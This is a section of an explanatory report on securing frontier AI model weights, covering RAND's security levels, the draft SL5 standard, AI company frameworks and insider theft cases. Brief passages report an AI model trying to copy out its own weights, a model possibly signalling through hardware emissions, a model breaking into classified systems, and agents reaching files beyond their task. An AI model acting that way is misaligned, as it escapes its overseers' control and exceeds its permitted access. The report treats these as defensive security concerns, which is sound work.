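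Attackers also cross the gap deliberately, usually with USB drives. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malware that did this over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Nearly half ran automatically when someone plugged in the drive. In 2008, one such program, Agent.btz, got into the Defense Department from a drive that someone found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. The response included creating US Cyber Command.

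An attacker can also get staff to make the connection. RAND describes how someone might disrupt an important service and wait for engineers, under pressure to fix it, to plug a debugging device into a system that should stay isolated. At SL5, a company must leave the system down instead. That rule would be much harder to follow than to write if the company's main model were out of action.

RAND's SL4 includes testing copied from the government. The company runs software that keeps trying to reach the internet from inside the protected system, and a team tries to get information out by hand. This is a better check than most in the record so far, because if the software reaches the internet, there is plainly a hole. NSA officials could mark a control as complete because somebody had written a report.

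### What SL5 adds to ordinary TS/SCI practice

Tests find a bad connection after it has opened, so it also matters how much data can leave before then. If a protected system is accidentally connected to the outside for an hour by a one-gigabit-per-second link, 450 gigabytes can get out, nearly half of a one-terabyte model. If the hardware can't send more than one megabit per second, the same accident exposes 450 megabytes, less than 0.05% of the model.

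Hardware limits on output are the biggest departure from classified practice. SIPRNet and JWICS exist so that people can share large amounts of information, and a low cap would defeat their purpose. SL5 includes the SL4 cap on continuous connections, which might be 50 gigabytes a year for a one-terabyte model.

SL5 also limits what people may carry out of a completely isolated network. RAND allows at most 50 gigabytes a month across all forms of communication, and several people must review and approve anything that leaves. Each storage device may hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, so a thief would need at least 100 devices to take the whole model. RAND suggested optical discs, the medium Manning used.

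At the monthly allowance of 50 gigabytes, removing a terabyte would take 20 months, but RAND cautiously assumes that a tenth of the file may be enough, which would take only two. The cap helps, but the main protection would have to come from reviewers who notice that the "test results" on a disc are an encrypted piece of a model. That makes someone who can approve transfers a more useful recruit for a spy than someone who can only request them.

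Another addition that SL5 inherits from SL4 is confidential computing, which keeps the decrypted weights sealed inside the processor. A computer on an ordinary classified network normally has to decrypt a file to use it, and an administrator of that computer may then be able to read it. RAND also requires the protection to withstand a physical attack on the chip, which was not assured with the AI chips of 2024.

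By March 2026 the gap was still open. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* found that commercial protections did not cover physical attacks and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host computer's processor for part of their isolation. This particularly weakens defence against insiders, since a technician who replaces a failed part has physical access to the machine. The draft also warned of composition attacks, in which someone leaks the weights by combining operations that are each permitted. One remedy is to let the chip run only complete bundles of operations that the company has checked in advance. Chip makers need years to build such features into a design, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to request them now.

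Finally, SL5 requires eight independent layers of defence, up from four at SL4. Reviewers test each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. If the layers really are independent and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through two is 9 per cent, through four 0.8 per cent, and through eight less than 0.01 per cent.

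But insiders are good at defeating several layers at once. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that one person, such as an administrator with rights over everything, can bypass all of them. The overall chance of a breach is then about 9.9 per cent with two layers, 1.8 per cent with four and 1.0 per cent with eight. Going from four layers to eight lowers the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, and a ninth would lower it by almost nothing. These probabilities are only illustrations, but they suggest that a company should put more effort into preventing any one person from bypassing all the layers than into adding more. The CIA's developers shared administrator passwords, so controls that were meant to be separate may have worked as a single layer.

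### A draft standard for companies

The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an attempt to work out what SL5 would take in practice. The effort is run from within a US non-profit organisation and has more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, data centre operators, chip makers and government security. Version 0.1 of its draft standard, dated March 2026, puts the technical group alone at 100 people. The acknowledgements name the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, though the draft notes that being named does not imply endorsement.

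The Task Force doesn't ask laboratories to work at SL5 today, but wants them to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the proposed national sprint to give the government and industry the same option through work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

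The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. It keeps NIST's text, fills in the blanks that NIST leaves for each organisation, and adds guidance, so a company that already uses SP 800-53 can see what SL5 would change. NIST's control on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people for commands that each organisation chooses. The overlay applies it to operations on the weights and their encryption keys, and adds that at least one of the two people must belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff. It also recommends enforcing the rule technically, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people.

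### Weight enclaves

The draft centers on a network that has no outside connections and can span several sites. Inside it are smaller, stricter zones called weight enclaves, which contain the computers that work directly on the weights to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it.

Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs inside an enclave, and researchers can't open an interactive coding session there. That should make Schulte's method much harder, since he relied on an administrator session he had left open. Outside the enclave, but still on the isolated network, researchers can try out code that has not been through the full human review, and AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments.

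Output limits cause trouble for a company that serves millions of customers, but the Task Force had in mind a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research, where the most valuable use of a model is internal. Experimental results are tiny compared with the weights, and the laboratory can shrink them further by processing them inside the enclave. According to the draft, the approach fails if a model is not much larger than the data that has to leave. The draft sets no bandwidth figure.

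Anything too big for the link must travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This would make it very hard to train one model across several sites, a problem the draft lists as unresolved. It also brings back portable drives as an official way to move whole models. Encryption and dual authorisation make this far safer than Manning's discs, but the courier and the two approvers become obvious targets for a recruiter.

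The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as another kind of insider. According to the draft, many of the defences against states would also help against such a model, but it leaves specific measures to later versions.

### Building rooms for computers

The physical rules come mostly from ICD 705. Computers that can reach protected information sit inside "Red Zones" with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing and normally no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following a colleague in, which members of Teixeira's wing said happened there. The draft bans all wireless devices and requires two authorised people to be present at all times, whereas Teixeira's colleagues sometimes worked alone for hours at night.

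ICD 705 was written for rooms that store documents, and some of its numbers seem ill-suited to a data centre. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A server that is running a model can't go in a safe, so the five-minute limit presumably applies. In that time, a thief could copy 150 gigabytes to a portable drive that writes 500 megabytes a second, which is more than RAND's cautious estimate of how much of a one-terabyte model they might need. Guards who meet the standard could therefore arrive too late, unless the weights are encrypted and the ports have been removed.

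Model weights are so large, and stray signals carry so little data, that many experts think leaking a full set this way is infeasible, according to RAND. But the signals can reveal keys, and RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost about $3,000. Full TEMPEST shielding against these signals therefore makes sense at SL5 mainly to protect keys and passwords.

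The draft's requirements go beyond those for a standard SCIF. It calls for shielded racks around an enclave's computers that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. One reason is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its own hardware's emissions. The draft also requires protected cabling for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if encrypted, while a standard SCIF needs it only for unencrypted traffic.

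### Five tiers in place of clearances

A private company can't grant security clearances, so the draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's form, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels it also interviews the employee and their references. The company would then hold a collection of personal records like the one at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

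Staff obligations increase with the level. Staff at SenL-3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, so a custodian must stay with a vendor who comes to repair a cooling unit.

The company rescreens its staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, with continuous monitoring in between. That is far more often than the old reinvestigations for government clearances, but less often than the six-monthly screening RAND recommended for people with weight access at SL3, two levels lower. The monitoring may make up the difference. A change of mind like Snowden's would be hard to detect on either schedule.

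### What a government can do that a company cannot

The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and lists its adequacy as an open question. A company may need to involve the government through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. The state has four particularly relevant advantages.

Government investigators can check police and intelligence records that an employer can't see. An employer might learn that a candidate has a business partner abroad, but only an intelligence service is likely to know that the partner works for another one. Lying on the real SF-86 is also a crime, whereas a candidate who lied on a company's version would normally lose only the job.

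Intelligence agencies can screen staff with polygraphs, which federal law has barred most private employers from doing since 1988. This may be the least important difference, because polygraphs are bad at detecting spies. Ana Montes passed one while she was working for Cuba.

The government has a counterintelligence service, the FBI, which can watch a suspect's private communications with a court's permission. A company mostly sees what happens on its own systems, and Winner did much of her preparation elsewhere. The FBI can also pose as a foreign buyer, as it did with Laatsch, and allied governments sometimes tell it when an insider approaches them. A company would probably never hear of such an approach.

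Criminal law is another difference, but a smaller one than what a cleared person agrees to, because theft of trade secrets is already a federal offence. A government employee with a clearance signs an agreement to lifelong secrecy, and the state can prosecute a breach decades later. A company has to rely largely on contracts, and California, home to many AI laboratories, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. The draft's restrictions on former custodians may therefore be weaker in practice than the text suggests.

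Some equipment is also unavailable. The NSA certifies "Type 1" encryption devices for government and its contractors. The draft instead uses a commercial standard that puts two devices from different suppliers in a row, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Government investigators cleared Manning, Snowden, Winner and Teixeira, so a company that does its own vetting probably loses little against someone who turns on it after joining. It loses more against an agent whom a state has trained and placed in advance, because intelligence records are the most likely way to spot one. SL5 is supposed to stop the most capable states, and RAND's experts thought those states very likely to succeed by placing such agents. Private vetting might therefore be adequate for SL3, the first level at which RAND counts insiders as a threat, but fall short of SL5.

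The Task Force has not settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and government clearances are of little help because they ordinarily go only to citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends technology control plans, which firms in other sectors have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. These plans include vetting but also limit access, so they depend less on judging a person's loyalty. Privacy law is another difficulty, and the draft questions whether a company could carry out the proposed monitoring in California or Illinois.

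### Who signs it off

Under ICD 705, a government official accredits each room. The draft gives this job to the company's chief security officer or site security manager. It lists as another open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since NSA officials overstated their progress to Congress and the cleared transcription firm in Herbig's study lied to its auditors. But government accreditation doesn't prove much either, as the CIA found.

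Hostile testing would be more convincing than either signature. For SL3 and above, RAND calls for an outside team to attack the system with an employee's log-in, full access to its design and a large budget. A chief security officer who had to publish whether that team reached the weights, even without details, would be much more credible than one who published a certificate.

The draft covers only the SL5 measures that take a long time to prepare, and its introduction says that most controls from existing high-security baselines will be necessary too. Later versions are to map the controls from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 (IL6), which applies to cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret and builds on FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253. A company should then be able to see which of its existing controls count towards SL5, but not whether it has matched TS/SCI, because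 IL6 stops a level below Top Secret.

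## 2025 to 2026: Insider controls at AI companies and the dispute over classifying their models

The SL5 draft looks ahead to 2028 or 2029. Until then, each AI company decides how well to guard its weights, and the leading ones publish frameworks that tie security to how dangerous a model is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some outside expectations. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table gives the 2025 versions.

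| Document | Date | Security it calls for | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard | In force from May 2025 | Protection from most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies | Leaves out staff who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | February 2025 | SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties; SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research | RAND counts them only from SL3 |
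| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | No RAND level; lists kinds of control | No stated benchmark |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Each company sets its own security goal | The goal must cover them |

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It said it had more than 100 security controls in place. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such large files.

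These are two of the measures that RAND thought most useful against insiders. But about a week before the release, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that this might exempt a large share of the technical staff. The standard would not have required protection against a developer in Schulte's position. The controls may still stop such a person, since a two-person rule works regardless of what Anthropic commits to in its policy, but Anthropic did not claim they would.

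In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions committed it to pausing development if it could not protect a model adequately. The new version no longer requires a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors, and relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports. In explaining the change, Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible. That is a fair reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't explain the gap in protection against insiders, which RAND expected companies to start closing at SL3.

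Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, criticised DeepMind's and OpenAI's commitments as too weak. He noted that SL2 does not protect against crime syndicates or insiders, yet DeepMind thought it enough for a model that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. DeepMind presents its levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and argues that one company's security achieves much less if others don't match it. Nevo wrote that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely. This criticism is slightly harsh, because OpenAI's framework lists kinds of control, such as access management, but an outsider could not use the list to check whether the company had done enough.

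The EU code calls for background checks on people who can reach unreleased weights, and for training in how to recognise insider threats. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined. The AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, which the European Commission can enforce from August 2026. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense, because protecting weights achieves little when a thief can get a better model for free.

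Outsiders' estimates of the companies' security have been lower than the companies' targets. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters wrote in April 2025, put its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, still working towards SL3. This was the forecasters' informed guess about a typical company, made without an audit.

### What three researchers could reach

Two break-ins in 2026 are better evidence because people tried to get into the companies' systems. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model in July to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. They then got into some internal systems, including OpenAI's main store of code. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where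 staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

Three researchers are far fewer than the ten experienced professionals RAND expects a company at SL3 to withstand. But neither break-in is known to have reached any weights, so both companies may guard their weights much better than their conversations and code. Even then, their research methods would still be exposed.

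Access within OpenAI also seems to have been broad for years. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Its density may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the people said it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified. Some staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

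OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, the shared repository does not contain the weights, and it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One person said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive leading the effort to secure internal systems, had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure.

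The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The staff mostly described how code and documents were handled, often in the past, while OpenAI's reply was mostly about weights and current practice. OpenAI had already started tightening access. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that it was restricting discussion of some new models to people admitted to the project and keeping some of its technology on offline computers. These measures are a private version of the compartments used for classified information. But OpenAI probably thinks it has a lot to fix, since it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security.

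### Linwei Ding: three files a day

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company did not involve model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files on the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses in its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors alleged in a 2025 indictment that he took more than 1,000 files, and they showed the jury more than 2,000 pages, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files.

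Even 1,000 files would average only about three a day, too few to stand out as bulk copying. According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. While he was there promoting it, an intern used his badge at Google several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

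Google had records of the uploads. But according to the indictment, it first searched them in late December 2023, 19 months after the first upload, when it learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. As with Winner and Schulte, the logs were most useful once an outside event gave investigators a reason to read them.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He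 found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison on the trade-secret counts. Sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, which the judge thought too short for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

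Harold Martin received nine years for hoarding classified files, though there was no evidence that he meant to give them to anyone. Ding received less than one year for copying secrets while he was building a business that could use them. The cases differ in many ways, including how long each man kept taking material, but they support one argument for classification. If the material Ding copied had been classified, keeping it without permission would have been a serious crime in itself, and prosecutors would not have had to prove that he meant to help a foreign government. The threat of a longer sentence did not stop Martin, however, and it is hard to know whether it would have stopped Ding.

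### A recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device in a San Francisco conference room where the company's leaders held meetings and briefings with government officials. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

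The allegations have not been tested at trial. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the complaint alleges that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI installed the room's first camera after finding the device, and prosecutors say it showed him looking behind the television on 5 October. They also say that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build and conceal such a recorder, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

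Prosecutors have not charged the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI with spying, and his lawyer denies any foreign involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The defence pointed out that he had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for 6 November. A judge ordered him held on 19 October, but by 25 November he was out on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). In early December prosecutors asked the court to revoke his $1 million bond, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors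 Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His lawyer said he had complied with all the bond's conditions.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Without access to any of these, a microphone could still pick up the kind of insight that RAND's experts thought could leak through an overheard phone call, and limits on outgoing network traffic would not affect it.

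Classified handling was designed to prevent this kind of theft. An accredited room has controlled doors and bans personal electronics, and staff with clearances must report their foreign contacts. The phone detectors Austin ordered for SCIFs might have found a recorder that used Wi-Fi. OpenAI responded quickly by the standards of earlier cases, and investigators think the device had been in place for about two days.

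Prosecutors also say that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If so, the tool raised the same problem as search on JWICS. An assistant that can read every internal document and answers whoever asks gives every employee access to all of them. The company has to check, for each question, whether the person asking needs the answer. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, reported that researchers drew the broader lesson that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach.

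### The copies that already sit on classified networks

Some weights have been on classified systems for years. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put a model based on GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud for US intelligence agencies, cut off from the internet. In 2025 Los Alamos installed OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. People carried the weights to the laboratory, much as the SL5 draft expects couriers to move models between enclaves. In June 2025 Anthropic announced a version of Claude for national security agencies and said that only people working in classified environments could use it.

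None of this classified the model itself. While cleared scientists at Los Alamos used o3 on an isolated machine, OpenAI was selling access to the same model over the internet. The secrets that the classified network protected were the scientists' questions and the documents they gave the model. A thief who wanted the weights could try whichever copy was less well protected, so the copy at Los Alamos could only add to the risk, however well the laboratory protected it. But if an agency trained a model further on secret documents, the new weights might reveal classified information, and officials would have to mark them as classified.

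US policy is likely to lead agencies to hold more copies of model weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, by contract or by other means. Holding their own copy of the weights is the surest way to do that. The memorandum also orders shared exchanges of data and models, accessible from several secure networks. Similarly wide sharing gave Manning access to the diplomatic cables. Querying a model is safer than searching a database because the user needs only the answers, but every network that hosts the weights needs administrators, who may be able to copy them.

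Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave reason to doubt those networks in June 2026, when he said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into classified systems within hours. Warner is well placed to hear of such things, but his account of the test is second-hand, and its meaning depends on where the model started. If testers had given Mythos an ordinary user's log-in, it would have confirmed what Teixeira's case already suggested, that an insider can reach far more than they need. If it had started from the public internet, it would have crossed a separation that is supposed to be complete, which would be much worse. Either result would be a reason to doubt that an existing classified network could guard weights, but not much evidence about a system whose hardware can release data only very slowly.

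### A government project

Some people want the government to take over the development of the most capable models. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company. He showed it to some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI that year. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that private companies could not withstand a determined state and that the government would end up running the work in secure facilities. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

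The best argument for this view is that the government can do things a company can't, such as check a candidate against intelligence records. But the government's own record with insiders is poor, and the scale would also be a problem. The original Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told the magazine that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an open bid for dominance would provoke China, which might respond with sabotage.

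Staff born abroad pose the hardest practical problem. AI Frontiers cited an estimate by the research group MacroPolo that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, judging by where they took their first degree. Among those working at US institutions, MacroPolo put the share at 38 per cent in 2022, with about as many from the United States. Some foreign-born staff have become citizens and could apply for clearances, but many could not.

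Nevo replies that SL5 would bind only the small groups who work directly with the weights, because most work in a laboratory doesn't require reading them. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 370 were born in the United States. It could easily find 20 people among the 370 to be custodians of the weights, which is as many as RAND suggested should be able to copy them at SL3. If it had to clear all 1,000, it could lose most of its staff or wait many months for them. Nevo's reply would be much weaker if research methods were also classified, because hundreds of people need to know them. Those in favour of secrecy therefore have to choose between guarding only the weights and guarding the methods too, which would disrupt nearly everyone's work.

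### A sprint towards SL5

Nevo proposes a middle course between a government project and leaving security to companies. He expects the market to underinvest in security, because a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not will fall behind them. Under his proposal, the government would spend two or three years developing what the companies need. It would help screen staff, which might require exemptions from employment law, and he cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent. It would also build very secure data centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

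The proposal includes a useful test of insider controls. Every quarter, teams from the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems, sometimes starting with an employee's log-in, and the companies would have to fix serious faults quickly. Auditors took three years to find that the NSA's repairs after Snowden's leaks were unfinished, but a team could have found some of the gaps within hours by trying to walk out with a file.

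The usual objection is that security slows research. Nevo answers that preparing the tools doesn't slow anything, since companies would adopt them only if models became important enough to need them. That is true of the preparation, but companies would then have to decide whether to adopt the tools when competition was fiercest. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, optional controls will protect very little, and a thief could take the weights long before companies had finished turning the controls on.

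### Voluntary standards

So far the US government has sought voluntary cooperation from AI companies. Trump's June memorandum told agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by early October 2026. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet personnel, test defences and improve security at data centres. Their help with vetting could fill the largest gap in private vetting without requiring anyone to hold a clearance, although the government would also learn a good deal about the staff it helped to vet. The published text does not classify any company's weights, but it provides for a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders can't be sure that the public text is the whole policy.

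On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page document, in which the companies agreed to controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that hack, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. None of the four commitments mentions theft of weights or insiders. An auditor could still examine both, but the accord would not require a company to allow it.

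Supporters of voluntary standards argue that companies know their own systems and have a strong incentive to protect assets that cost so much to make. Companies can also change a control in a week, whereas the Pentagon took twenty months after Teixeira's arrest to replace a directive. But outsiders mostly have only the company's word that a control works. Some officials seem to recognise this problem. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the task force that Trump announced in October to coordinate AI policy, said that it was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying, "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies."

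Classification would make that kind of checking harder for everyone outside the government. A university researcher without a clearance could not study a classified model, and a journalist could not report much about one. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks and complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. If the same information were classified, employees who disclosed it could go to prison, as Winner did when she was sentenced to 63 months for leaking one report.

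Supporters of classification reply that cleared auditors can examine what the public can't, as they did at the NSA, and that Congress can question officials in closed hearings. Officials could avoid much of the conflict by restricting only the weights and leaving test results, accident reports and safety research open, since hardly anyone outside a company needs the weights to judge whether a model is dangerous. But officials tend to classify too much, and someone would have to insist on keeping a test result public each time it embarrassed the company or the government.

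### Rules written for persons

These positions all assume that an insider is human, but AI agents now write code, run experiments and search internal files at the companies that make them. The executive order's conditions for access fit agents badly. An agent has no debts or foreign contacts to investigate, and no court could enforce an agreement it signed. It usually works through an employee's account or a service account, and it may open material outside the employee's need to know. It is also unclear how two-person control applies when one of the two is software, and two copies of the same model are hardly independent. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, described in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance treats an agent as a possible source of an incident and advises companies to give it as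 little access as its task allows. This is a form of need-to-know, and software can enforce it more strictly on an agent than an agency can on an analyst. The guidance does not settle who is responsible when an agent with permission to read the weights does something nobody asked for.
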